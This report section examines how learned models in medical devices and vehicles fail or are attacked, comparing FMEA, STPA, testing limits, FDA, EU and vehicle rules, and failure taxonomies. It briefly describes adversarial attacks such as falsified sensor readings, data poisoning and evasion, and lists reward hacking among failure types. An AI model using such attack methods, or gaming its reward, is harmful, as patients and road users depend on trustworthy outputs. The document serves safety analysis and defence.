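In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through a design part by part and list the ways each part can fail and what would follow. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection, where 10 means that nobody would notice in time. Many makers multiply the three scores to rank the failures. The table shows two hypothetical entries for a glucose adviser.

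| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false high reading leads to an insulin overdose | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| The app loses a meal entry and recommends slightly too little insulin | 4 | 6 | 6 | 144 |

The multiplied scores are equal, but one failure can kill the patient and the other causes an afternoon of mildly high glucose. The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as a severity of 4, and multiplying the scores lets a frequent nuisance count as much as a rare death. The car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook, from the trade groups AIAG and VDA, replaced the multiplication with a table that gives most weight to severity.

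"Occurrence" also has little meaning when an attacker can choose when a fault happens. A continuous glucose monitor that takes 288 readings a day would be affected about once a year by a software fault that corrupts one reading in 100,000. An attacker who learns how to trigger the fault could corrupt every reading. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) warns makers that a fault may be an acceptable software risk when it appears sporadically, but not when someone can make it happen continuously.

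In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a maker could replace the occurrence score with a score for the access, skill and money an attack would take. The maker would need to revise that score often, because a newly published tool can suddenly make a difficult attack easy. FMEA still works well for finding worn connectors and flat batteries, but it is weaker when every part works and the danger comes from the connections between them.

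### Starting from the dangerous action

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts from the dangerous action and works back to its causes. It has four steps:

1. Name the harms to prevent and the hazards that lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what sends each command and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe.
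4. Work out what could bring that about, including faults, delays, human mistakes and attacks.

For example, a phone app with a learned model might receive glucose readings from a wearable sensor, injection records from a connected insulin pen, and meals that the patient types in. Its command is a recommended dose, which the patient injects. The table applies the four standard questions of step 3.

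| When is the command unsafe? | Example | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The app sends it when it should not | It recommends a correction dose at a normal glucose level | The sensor reads high, someone falsifies the reading, or the phone has paired with another person's sensor |
| The app fails to send it | It recommends nothing at a very high level | The sensor has disconnected, and the patient takes the blank screen to mean that no dose is necessary |
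| The timing or order is wrong | It recommends a mealtime dose long after the meal | The patient's meal entry arrives late |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | It keeps recommending corrections after the patient has injected enough | The pen's record has not reached the app |

In the last row, every part may be working. Suppose the patient's glucose really is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110, and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The app correctly recommends 2.8 units, and the patient injects them. If the pen's record is late and the insulin has not yet started to act, the app recommends another 2.8 units. The combined 5.6 units would lower glucose by about 280 mg/dL, which is more than the starting level of 250.

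A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would find this overdose risk if someone thought to list a late injection record as a failure of the insulin pen. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) leads to it more directly, because the analyst has to ask when a repeated dose would be dangerous. The answer becomes a design rule, such as having the app recommend no correction dose until it has an up-to-date injection record. The rule also helps against an attacker who blocks the pen's messages, because that would cause the same overdose.

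Mitra and colleagues applied a security version of STPA to d-Nav. They took excess insulin as the unsafe action and traced it back to the connected equipment through which false readings could enter. They also list recalls that involve such connections. One heart-monitoring kit could give inaccurate results because nobody had validated the link between its phone software and its monitors. Some versions of the Dario glucose app could log the same reading twice, which led to a recall of 126,271 units.

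STPA gives no probabilities, so a maker still has to decide which scenarios to deal with first, and the list can be long. Mitra and colleagues generate scenarios with a language model that doesn't account for defences the device already has, so an analyst has to discard the scenarios that no longer matter.

After an accident, investigators can use the same control diagram in a companion method, called CAST, to look for missing or inadequate safeguards. Mitra and colleagues describe earlier work that applied CAST to more than 10,000 adverse event reports on surgical robots, covering 14 years. Combining many reports can expose a weakness that looks like bad luck in a single report, although the analysis depends on what people chose to report.

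### What does a passed test prove?

A robustness test takes inputs with known correct answers, damages them in a controlled way and measures how much worse the model does. For the glucose adviser, testers might delete every tenth reading, delay the meal entries by 20 minutes or raise all readings by 15 mg/dL. It makes sense to base the pass mark on dangerous doses, because average accuracy can stay high while a few doses become deadly.

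Such a test fixes every input in advance, whereas in a simulation the device's action affects its next input. A virtual patient's glucose falls after an insulin dose, and a simulated car that brakes late is closer to the obstacle in the next frame. Testers can therefore see whether a small error grows or corrects itself, and they can stage emergencies that would be unethical to try on people.

In adversarial testing, people or programs search for the input that does the most damage. To test the adviser, they might look for the series of plausible readings that produces the largest overdose without triggering an alarm.

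Suppose the adviser makes no dangerous recommendation in $n$ independent simulated cases. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an adviser makes no dangerous recommendations in 1,000 cases, its maker can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous recommendations is below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, an adviser that updates its recommendation with each of 288 daily readings could still make a dangerous one on more than half of all days.

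The calculation also applies only to cases like those in the test. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) cites a 2022 review in which 70 of 86 radiology systems did worse on data from outside their training and validation sets. About half of the systems did at most 5% worse, and a few did more than 20% worse. A maker's own test therefore usually overstates performance somewhat and occasionally overstates it by a lot, and the maker cannot tell which from that test alone.

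Adversarial testing gives no comparable limit on the failure rate. A pass shows only that these testers found no successful attack with the time, access and methods they had. Their access may not have covered the whole system. Chase, Christey Coley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cybersecurity Risk Analysis for Medical Devices in the Era of Evolving Technologies* that makers can find it hard to run security tests on cloud services that other companies manage.

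A passing test result also applies to only one version of the model. Kim describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a language model, BERT, several times and changed only the random starting values of its final layer. The accuracies of the resulting versions differed by tens of percentage points. This variation is a good reason to test each update, but it doesn't justify banning updates, because a maker can keep the best version and discard the rest.

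### How many makers assess security before sale?

Mitra and colleagues looked for security assessments in the public summaries that makers submit to the FDA. For over 65% of the AI devices, the summary either omitted the assessment method or described one the researchers considered inadequate. The first summary to mention a security risk assessment dates from 2014, and recent summaries mention one more often.

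This is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds, because a summary is a short public document and may leave out work the maker did. Kim cites a review of AI devices in which over half of the validation studies did not report their sample size, though every one of them must have had a sample.

The 65% also counts devices with no security information in their public summaries together with devices whose methods the researchers judged too weak. Their standard is demanding because they consider existing techniques insufficient for connected devices with learned models, and they are developing an alternative. Many of the devices also went on sale before makers had a specific legal duty to submit security information. The finding still shows that hospitals and patients usually cannot check a device's security from its public summary.

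### Duties for medical devices in the United States

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on 29 March 2023, sets security requirements for makers of "cyber devices". A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. Before sale, the maker must submit a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The law does not prescribe a test against false glucose readings or altered scans.

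The FDA's cybersecurity guidance is more detailed but not binding. The current version is final and dates from 3 February 2026. According to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026), this version is a type of revision meant for minor changes and aligns the guidance with a new quality-system rule.

One of the guidance's more useful recommendations is that makers explain how a device would withstand an attack that could harm many patients at once. The FDA gives the example of bedside monitors that all restart together when there are too few staff to watch every patient. This concern is realistic. Chase and colleagues mention a ransomware attack that affected cancer treatment at more than 170 facilities by hitting the cloud services of Elekta, which makes radiotherapy equipment. The FDA also recommends that makers track how long they take to fix a vulnerability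 and how long the fix takes to reach devices in use.

For abnormal inputs, the main duty is the quality-system rule's more general requirement that makers manage risks and validate that a device can meet the requirements of its intended use. Makers can largely decide which unusual patients, sensor faults and missing records to account for.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software deals with learned models more directly. Mitra and colleagues report that the risks it names include data poisoning, model evasion and performance drift caused by attackers. But the Federal Register notice states that the draft is "not final nor is it for implementation", and in early 2026 the FDA still listed it as guidance to finalise. Kim's article, which cites web pages visited as late as July 2026, also treats it as a draft.

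By contrast, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final. Such a plan describes how a maker intends to change a model and how it will assess each change. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that changes within an agreed plan do not need a new submission. A maker could use a plan to retrain a model quickly after a hospital's patient population changes, but the plan's tests would then be the main protection against an update that causes other failures.

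Once a device is on sale, makers must report certain malfunctions and injuries, but gradual drift seldom qualifies. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has told the agency to report whether it needs new powers to oversee that performance.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly covers both abnormal and adversarial inputs. High-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which makers may achieve through backups or fail-safe plans. The systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, this protection must include measures against data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err.

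These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act itself, including safety components in road traffic management, which could include a learned signal controller. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Cars have their own approval rules, and the Act requires the EU to take Article 15 into account when it writes new approval rules for AI in vehicles.

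The phrases "as resilient as possible" and "where appropriate" leave much of the required testing undefined. A maker could reasonably argue that a robustness test with noisy readings is enough, or a regulator ask that experts attack the system. Technical standards will have to settle much of this.

### Duties for road vehicles

US carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, without needing federal approval for each model before sale. NHTSA can investigate afterwards. An NHTSA standing order, last amended in June 2025, requires companies to report serious crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance within five days, and many lesser crashes of automated vehicles monthly.

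The order applies to crashes whatever their cause, including spoofed sensors and fog. But it doesn't cover dangerous behaviour that causes no crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

If a company decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, it must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a remedy, even if nobody has been hurt. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers showed that they could take over a Jeep remotely. The attack did not involve a learned model, but the recall set a precedent for recalling cars over a security weakness alone.

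Two international standards offer guidance on design, although neither is a law. ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise when a system has no broken parts but cannot handle a situation. Under it, makers search for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual vehicle, and then show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The flooded road in San Antonio is a good example of such a condition. The standard excludes cyberattacks, which carmakers handle under ISO/SAE 21434.

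ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts road-safety engineering to learned components. It covers the choice of training data, the analysis of a model's errors and checks after release. It too deals mainly with error rather than attack, so a company that follows both documents still needs a separate security analysis. Separating error from attack is awkward for learned models because a sticker and a patch of dirt can make a model misread a sign in the same way. The sticker may go untested if the safety team tests only dirt and the security team tests only the car's network.

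### Does device law suit learned software?

Kim argues that US device law is the wrong framework for medical AI. By Kim's count, 1,195 of 1,247 authorised AI devices (96%) reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device need not contain AI. The chain of predecessors for WRDensity, a program that assesses breast density, goes back to at least 1991 and includes products without AI.

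A similar design is good evidence of similar behaviour for a catheter but not for a learned model, because two networks with the same structure can learn different things from their data. Kim also objects that the FDA assigns risk mainly by a product's purpose and pays little attention to the technology. As a result, software that analyses snoring is in the same risk class as software that assesses strokes.

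Kim also worries about use beyond the approved purpose. A program that only flags possible strokes for urgent review may be right so often that doctors start to treat the absence of a flag as a negative diagnosis. They are then relying on it for patients and images that the maker may never have tested. Drug trials at least establish which doses are safe, but a 510(k) submission need not establish under what conditions a model stops working.

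Kim goes too far in describing the 510(k) route as having no testing requirements, since the Congressional Research Service lists performance testing among the things the FDA compares. A fairer complaint is that the law does not require a trial on new patients. Kim would also treat simple linear models as ordinary software because people can inspect their weights, but inspecting the weights does not show whether a model works on a particular hospital's patients. Epic's first sepsis model was of this kind, and it still did poorly at Michigan.

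Kim considers three remedies. The FDA could regulate AI like drugs, which also need testing because nobody can predict all their effects from their structure. But its drug reviewers have less experience with software, and requiring a new application for every version of a model would delay fixes. A new FDA centre for medical AI could build expertise and test data, though Kim concedes that the centre is unlikely to be a priority after the agency's staff cuts in 2025. The most modest proposal is to keep regulating AI under device law and require each AI device to do at least as well as its predecessor on recent data that it was not trained on.

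People who want to adapt device law can point out that Congress already did so in 2022, when it added the security duties and the change plans without needing a new agency. The Congressional Research Service reports that some stakeholders consider the FDA's existing powers sufficient. Device law also covers the sensors, pumps and software around a model, where many of the failures in this report start.

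Kim's modest proposal seems the best of the three. It would fix the weakest part of the 510(k) comparison and leave the rest of the system in place. But data from a recent sample of ordinary patients would include few sensor faults and probably no attacks, so a model could pass the test and still fail easily on such inputs. The required test would also need to include damaged and falsified inputs, with a separate pass mark for each.

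## What should a taxonomy of these failures contain?

A regulator needs an agreed list of the kinds of damaged or falsified input before it can set a separate pass mark for each. A taxonomy is such a list, with rules for assigning cases to categories. Investigators can use it to compare incidents, testers to check that they have tried every known kind of failure, and designers to choose defences.

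The best categories depend on how the taxonomy will be used. An investigator counting incidents needs a few broad ones, since 40 reports spread over 200 categories would leave most of them empty. A tester needs narrow ones, because "bad sensor data" does not specify whether to delay the readings, delete them or raise them by 15 mg/dL. A designer needs categories that group failures by the change that would prevent them, even if the failures look quite different.

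### One false reading under existing schemes

In the earlier example, either a damaged sensor or an attacker could produce a glucose reading of 250 mg/dL when the true level is 120. NIST's taxonomy has a code for the attack, NISTAML.022 (evasion), but none for the damaged sensor, because Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws that cause failures without an attacker. Investigators usually start without knowing the cause, so they can't use this taxonomy until they have done much of their work.

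The taxonomy describes known attacks very precisely. It classifies them by the type of AI system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Some attacks appear under more than one goal. For example, clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker cannot change the labels on the training examples, appears under two because it can either stop a model from working or make it give wrong answers. This is reasonable, but anyone who adds up the categories will count the attack twice.

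*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) covers both attacks and accidents, listing 11 intentional failures and six unintentional ones. The researchers, from Microsoft and Harvard, wanted to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary. They had noticed that software developers and lawyers tended to think of these failures as ordinary software attacks, such as data theft. But in seven of the 11 attacks, the attacker gains no unauthorised access in the usual sense. For example, someone who submits an altered X-ray sends it the same way a legitimate user would.

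According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, the list led Microsoft to change its development process so that engineers check for these threats before they deploy a system. The company's guidance for these checks, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, follows the list. Neither document measures whether failures became less common.

In the 2019 list, the false glucose reading is a "perturbation attack" if someone altered it and perhaps a "common corruption" if the sensor did, and nothing links the two entries. The unintentional half also mixes kinds of category. "Distributional shifts" describes a change in the data, "reward hacking" describes a system that earns its reward in a way its designers did not want, and "incomplete testing" describes something the makers failed to do. A model that fails in a new hospital could belong under both distributional shifts and incomplete testing.

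Medical regulators have the opposite problem, because their codes for device problems do not separate attacks from accidents. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) publishes these codes in Annex A, which has 27 top-level categories. A09, the category for wrong or unexpected output, would probably include both the false glucose reading, whatever its cause, and a badly calibrated sepsis score. Ren and colleagues found A09 problems for 26 of the 903 AI devices they studied. A11 groups problems with conventional programs and AI systems together.

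The IMDRF has separate lists for investigation findings and effects on the patient, which is useful because a coder can record a wrong reading at once and add the cause later. The main gap is that the top-level problem codes do not identify which part of the device went wrong when a learned model gives a bad answer.

In road transport, the triggering conditions in ISO 21448 are useful because testers can recreate many of them. But a condition alone does not identify the error, since low sun may cause a missed pedestrian, a phantom obstacle or late braking. The standard also excludes attacks, and because each manufacturer compiles its own conditions, two companies may describe the same flooded road differently.

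### Separating reasons from visible errors

A study in England's National Health Service (NHS) shows the benefit of recording why a failure happened separately from how it appears. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to look for prescribing problems in the records of 277 patients, and an experienced clinician judged its answers. The model flagged that something was wrong for all 206 patients who had a problem, but its answer was completely right for only 46.9% of the 277.

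The researchers coded 178 failures in 148 patients.

| Reason for the failure | Failures | One way it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Too confident despite uncertainty | 51 | Advised action before gathering information |
| Applied a guideline without adapting it to the patient | 49 | Advised a frail 80-year-old to restart every heart drug she had stopped |
| Misunderstood how UK healthcare works | 30 | Treated two tablets that make up one dose as a mistaken duplicate |
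| Got facts wrong | 25 | Misstated what a heart drug contains |
| Chose an unsafe route to a sensible goal | 23 | Advised stopping at once a drug that needs tapering |

This coding helps in deciding which fixes to fund. Giving the model a reliable drug database would address at most the 25 factual errors, or 14% of the total. Someone who had coded the errors only as "wrong advice" might have spent the whole budget on the database.

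The reasons for the failures are much less certain than the visible errors, though. In 42 of the failures under overconfidence, the model advised acting before gathering enough information, and Normand and colleagues describe 12 similar failures under unsafe routes. These 54 failures look much alike, so their category depends on the coder's view of why the model made them. The study gives no measure of whether a second coder would have chosen the same reasons. The clinician also saw the model's answers before judging each case, which probably made the clinician more likely to agree with the model.

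Some reasons may also point to the wrong part of the system. The records contained coded entries but no free-text notes, so the model often lacked information about a patient's prognosis or wishes. Some of the 49 failures to adapt a guideline may therefore come from missing data rather than poor reasoning. The researchers attribute the errors about UK practice to a gap in the model's knowledge. But they had told the model in its instructions that doctors often combine prescriptions to reach a dose, and it still flagged such pairs as mistakes, so more knowledge may not fix that error. They also told the model to be decisive, which may have caused some of the overconfidence.

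The clinician graded the harm that each failure would probably cause if someone followed the advice without checking it. The grades were no harm for 48.3% of failures, mild harm for 43.5%, moderate harm for 7.5% and severe harm for one failure. A taxonomy should keep these judgements about possible harm separate from harm that happened. The grades come from reviews of long-term medication, where there is often time to correct a mistake. The same kinds of error could be much more dangerous in an automated insulin pump.

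### Deriving the categories automatically

Instead of writing categories in advance, researchers can derive them from a system's own records. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, do this for software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent's record, or trace, contains its messages and actions. The method, AdaMAST, works as follows:

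1. Language models read a sample of traces and identify the subject, the agents' roles and recurring trouble, such as loops or answers that break off.
2. They propose failure codes under three fixed headings, for the overall system, for particular roles and for the subject matter.
3. They merge duplicates and discard codes that no trace supports.
4. Four language models independently label traces that played no part in writing the codes. If they agree well enough and the codes cover enough of the failures, the taxonomy passes. Otherwise the method revises the codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

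Each heading corresponds to a kind of remedy. A system-level code means the software around the agents needs repair, a role code means one agent's job needs to change, and a subject code means more knowledge of the task is needed.

Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between language models shows that the codes are consistent but not that they are correct. They therefore compared the labels with those of four human experts on 117 traces. With the same models and instructions, the derived codes scored 0.68 and a hand-written list scored 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is good evidence that the derived codes identify broad kinds of failure that people recognise.

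The method would be harder to apply to a physical device. The method keeps a code only if a trace supports it, so an attack that has never happened gets no code. Device failures can also be much rarer than agent failures. In one set of 223 traces from programming tasks, the median trace received five failure codes, whereas a car may drive a million miles between illegal passes of a school bus. A device's log also may not contain the facts that reveal the failure. An insulin app's log contains the false reading of 250 but not the true level of 120, so a language model that reads the log would classify the app's response to the high reading as correct.

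Codes that change with the system also make comparison over time difficult. In a run on mathematics problems, the taxonomy shrank from 36 codes to 16 as the agents changed. Such changes help an engineer improve one product, but a regulator could not use the two versions to tell whether a failure had become less common. AdaMAST could still be useful for written records about devices, such as a robotaxi company's log of requests for remote help, if someone maps its codes to a stable list.

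### A combined scheme

The scheme below is this report's own synthesis. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested it on a large set of incidents. It has eight fields, which a coder fills in separately.

| Field | Question for the coder | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the chain | Where did the decision first go wrong? | Training data, sensor, data path, model, decision rule, human or actuator |
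| Origin | What made the input wrong or unfamiliar? | Attack, fault, shift, rare event, misuse, or nothing (ordinary input) |
| Form of the error | How did the decision differ from the right one? | Miss, false alarm, wrong size, wrong timing, unwarranted confidence |
| Pattern | How did the failures arrive? | Single (one at a time), gradual, simultaneous |
| Detectability | What could have revealed the problem? | The device itself, a check on the input, another source, the outcomes of many cases |
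| Fallback | What did the device do next? | Nothing, withheld an answer, kept an old value, used a simpler controller, asked a human, stopped |
| Consequence | What happened, or could have happened? | Nothing, disruption, damage, injury, death, each marked actual or possible |
| Strength of evidence | How do we know? | Worked example, simulation, test on real equipment, unverified report, maker's account, independent record |

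Every field also allows "unknown", and a coder can give more than one value. "Ordinary input" is necessary because a poor model can fail on normal data.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) groups 15 failures of language-model applications by whether they arise in the input, the model's reasoning or the connected software. The first field extends this grouping to include the sensors in a medical device or car and the people who act on its output.

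Separate fields keep the coder's task manageable. The first four fields have 20 values in total, not counting "unknown", whereas a single list of every combination would have $6 \times 6 \times 5 \times 3 = 540$ entries to search. Separate fields also let an investigator select all timing errors without deciding in advance that timing is the most important feature.

The next two tables apply the scheme to six cases from earlier sections. The blood sample entry refers to the worked example in which an analyser reads lactate too low. The sepsis entry refers to Epic's first model at Michigan.

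| Case | Place | Origin | Form | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread blood sample | Sensor | Fault | Miss | Simultaneous |
| Sepsis model | Model | Ordinary input, perhaps shift | Miss, false alarm | Single |
| Falsified glucose reading | Data path | Attack | Wrong size | Single |
| Flood recall | Model or decision rule | Rare event | Wrong size | Single |
| San Francisco blackout | Human | Rare event | Wrong timing | Simultaneous |
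| Invented vehicles at a signal | Data path | Attack | Wrong timing | Single |

| Case | Detectability | Fallback | Consequence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread blood sample | Another source | Nothing | Possible injury | Worked example |
| Sepsis model | Outcomes of many cases | Nothing | Possible injury | Independent record |
| Falsified glucose reading | Another source | Nothing | Possible death | Simulation |
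| Flood recall | The device itself | Slowed but continued | Actual damage | Maker's account |
| San Francisco blackout | The device itself | Asked a human | Actual disruption | Maker's account, independent record |
| Invented vehicles at a signal | A check on the input | Nothing | Possible disruption | Simulation |

Some useful groups span both sectors. The misread blood sample and the falsified glucose reading have different origins, but a second measurement could reveal either error. In the flood and the blackout, the cars had already detected something unusual, so they needed a better response more than a better detector.

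The last column helps readers avoid a misleading comparison. Both attacks come from simulations, so their making up a third of the table is no evidence that attacks cause a third of failures. Anyone who counts coded cases should count each level of evidence separately.

The flood case was hard to classify under the scheme. The car slowed when it should have stopped, which is a response of the wrong size, but a coder could also call it a miss if the software had mistaken deep water for shallow. The fallback list lacks a value for "slowed but continued", which a revised version should probably add.

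### Hard calls

The analyser in the blood-sample case is new, so a coder might choose "shift" instead of "fault". The choice depends on which analyser is accurate. If the laboratory tests a reference sample and the new analyser reads it wrongly, the origin is a fault. If the new analyser is right and the old one read too high, the model learned from biased data and the origin is a shift. The alarm would fail in the same way in both cases, but recalibrating the new analyser would help only if the origin is a fault.

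Attacks and unusual inputs are also easy to confuse. Guan and colleagues list adversarial inputs among the anomalies, but a plausible false glucose reading lies well inside the range of the training data. The scheme therefore records an input's origin regardless of how unusual the input looks.

The term "misuse" is a problem because it suggests intent. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) criticises Peter Neumann's 1994 list of computer risks for using it, arguing that it leaves out accidental oversights. That seems slightly unfair, since the list has a separate entry for inadvertent mistakes in using a system. In the combined scheme, misuse means using a device outside its instructions without intending to deceive it, as when a patient uses expired test strips. A clinic that alters its own scans to win an insurer's approval is an attacker, even though it is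 allowed to open the files.

A confident wrong answer could fit two forms of error. If a model gives a 99% probability that a malignant tumour is harmless, the coder should record a miss, and add "unwarranted confidence" only if the high figure affected what happened next, for example if it led a doctor to skip a biopsy. Without this condition, nearly every error by an overconfident model would receive the second code, making it useless for telling failures apart.

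The taxonomy should allow "unknown" as an entry, because many incidents have no known cause. For example, the reports on the TruDi surgical system do not show whether its learned component helped to calculate the position of the instruments, so the failure's place in the chain is unknown. The origin should also be entered as unknown if nobody examined the logs. The failure to find an attacker is not enough to justify entering "fault". Makers might abuse this option to avoid awkward findings, but a high share of unknowns still shows which products need better logs.

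Other incidents have several causes. In the school-bus recall, for example, a wrong prediction and a badly ordered driving rule both contributed. A coder can record every link where a realistic correction would probably have prevented the outcome. This rule avoids arguments about which cause was the real one, but causes can then outnumber incidents. A report should give both totals, as the NHS study does with its 178 failures in 148 patients.

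### Do two coders agree?

Two people who code the same incidents will agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of incidents on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into "sensor" and "model". Each coder uses each label 50 times, and they agree on 80 incidents. They would agree on half by chance, so kappa is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$, meaning they achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance.

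Kappa is especially useful for rare codes such as "attack". Suppose one coder marks four of the 100 incidents as attacks, the other marks three, and only one incident is on both lists. They disagree about five incidents, so they agree on 95%, which sounds excellent. But chance agreement is

$$p_e = 0.04 \times 0.03 + 0.96 \times 0.97 = 0.932,$$

and kappa is only about 0.26. The coders agree that most incidents are not attacks but can't reliably agree on which ones are. A taxonomy that reported only the 95% would hide its weakness in the category that security teams care about most.

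Two investigators on Ren and colleagues' team reached a kappa of 0.80 when they assigned IMDRF codes to European safety notices, which is high for documents of uneven quality. However, those codes describe problems that the manufacturer has usually named in the notice, and working out the origin of an input is harder. Written decision rules and example cases should help. AdaMAST's language models keep a shared record of these and of pairs of codes that they often confuse, and human coders could do the same.

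Coders can agree perfectly and still be wrong. HeartFlow attributed a false negative to an analyst's mistake, and two coders who read only the company's explanation would both enter "human", whether or not it was correct. To test the codes' accuracy, a study needs some incidents whose causes investigators have established independently, from logs or by reproducing the failure.

### Does the scheme cover new incidents?

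A taxonomy can fit every incident its designers studied and still fail on the next one. The simplest test is to finish the taxonomy, collect later incidents and count how many fit none of its categories. An "other" category makes this test meaningless unless testers count every case in it as a failure.

The NHS study allows a small, informal test of the combined scheme, which was not designed for medication reviews. The model's failure to notice that a patient lacked folic acid was a miss in form. Flagging two tablets that make up one dose was a false alarm, and stopping a drug without tapering it was wrong timing. The advice to the frail 80-year-old fits less well. It followed the guidelines and aimed at prevention, when her treatment should probably have put comfort first. A coder could call each recommendation a false alarm, but that would hide the main problem, so the scheme may need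 a value for pursuing the wrong goal.

Statisticians can also estimate how often new kinds of failure will appear. If $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once among $n$ observations, the Good-Turing estimate is

$$P(\text{next one is a new kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{n}.$$

If many kinds of failure have occurred only once, there are probably other kinds that haven't been seen yet. With 200 incidents and 12 kinds that have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 6%.

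*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to decide when to stop testing. A developer who checks the ordinary estimate after every test, and stops as soon as it looks good, will sometimes stop because of luck. The paper's method gives an upper limit on the chance of an unseen failure that holds however often the developer checks. The method worked on records of coding agents, but the paper does not test it on physical devices. One of the paper's definitions of "new" suits engineers well because it counts a failure as new if no existing fix would deal with it.

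Even a low limit on the chance of a new kind of failure can allow many of them. If the chance is one in 1,000 per decision, a glucose app that makes 288 decisions a day could produce one every three or four days at first. The basic method also assumes that test cases are independent and resemble those in use. Li, Hays and colleagues can correct for a known difference between test cases and those in use, but an attacker who looks for an untested weakness will not follow any known distribution.

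Incident reports violate the assumption in a simpler way. One mammography machine produced 184 of the 266 early reports on AI devices. If eight kinds of failure each appeared once, all on other machines, the estimate would be 8/266, or 3%, with that machine's reports and 8/82, or about 10%, without them. The 3% figure mostly reflects how often one product repeated the same few faults.

### Do different codes lead to different remedies?

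A distinction that never changes what anyone does is probably not worth recording. To test a distinction, researchers could give engineers pairs of incidents that differ only in that code, hide the codes, and ask for a remedy for each incident. If the engineers keep proposing the same remedy for both, researchers can merge the two codes.

For a false glucose reading, "fault" and "attack" should probably be separate categories because they call for different remedies. A finger-prick check would help with both, but replacing the sensor helps only with a fault, and authenticating its messages helps only with some attacks. It is less clear that "shift" and "rare event" should be separate. Retraining makes more sense for a lasting change in patients than for a single storm, but flooding that hits a city every winter could be either.

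A stronger test is whether people who use the scheme make better decisions. Cemri and colleagues tested this with software agents instead of people. On 50 programming tasks, repeated three times, an agent solved 64.0% when given no list of failures, 67.3% with a general list and 70.7% with a list derived from its own past traces. No comparable experiment seems to exist for people who investigate devices.

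They also found that when a language model had to check a run against every code before predicting whether the run had succeeded, its accuracy fell by 13 to 24 percentage points because it predicted failure too often. Human investigators may behave differently, but a long form that requires an answer in every field could lead them to invent a cause, which is another reason to allow "unknown".

### One shared scheme or several?

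Supporters of separate schemes can argue that the details differ too much for a shared one. A cardiologist needs codes for heart rhythms, while a lidar engineer needs codes for missing reflections. The derived taxonomies support this view. Cemri and colleagues compared the taxonomies for six subjects by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of codes two lists share divided by the number of distinct codes across both. The average was 0.14, about the overlap between two lists of 20 codes that share five ($5/35 \approx 0.14$).

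The overlap rose to 0.50 when the researchers translated the codes into a fixed set of broad failures, such as running out of space or getting the format wrong, so the subjects had much more in common at the general level. Some of the low overlap between the original codes may also come from similar failures having different names. All six subjects were tasks for software agents, and the overlap between an insulin pump and a traffic signal could be lower.

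A shared taxonomy can help one sector learn from another's failures. A hospital that learns how robotaxis' requests for human help piled up in San Francisco might check whether its doctors could handle every suspicious result from a broken analyser at once. That lesson is easier to find if both sectors' databases record "simultaneous" and "asked a human" than if one files the event under "traffic signal" and the other under "laboratory equipment".

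A general list may also provide much of the benefit. In the programming test above, it accounted for half of the total gain. In a second test, a different agent solved 68% of tasks with the general list and 70% with its own list, a difference of one task out of 50.

A short set of shared fields, with detailed codes for each sector underneath, would probably work best. Hospitals and carmakers could keep the codes they already use. Ren and colleagues used a public table that matches FDA problem codes to IMDRF ones, and a similar table could link both to the shared fields. However, a table can't supply information missing from old reports. A report coded as "wrong output" doesn't show whether the sensor or the model was at fault, so reporters would have to start recording the failure's place in the chain and its origin in new reports.
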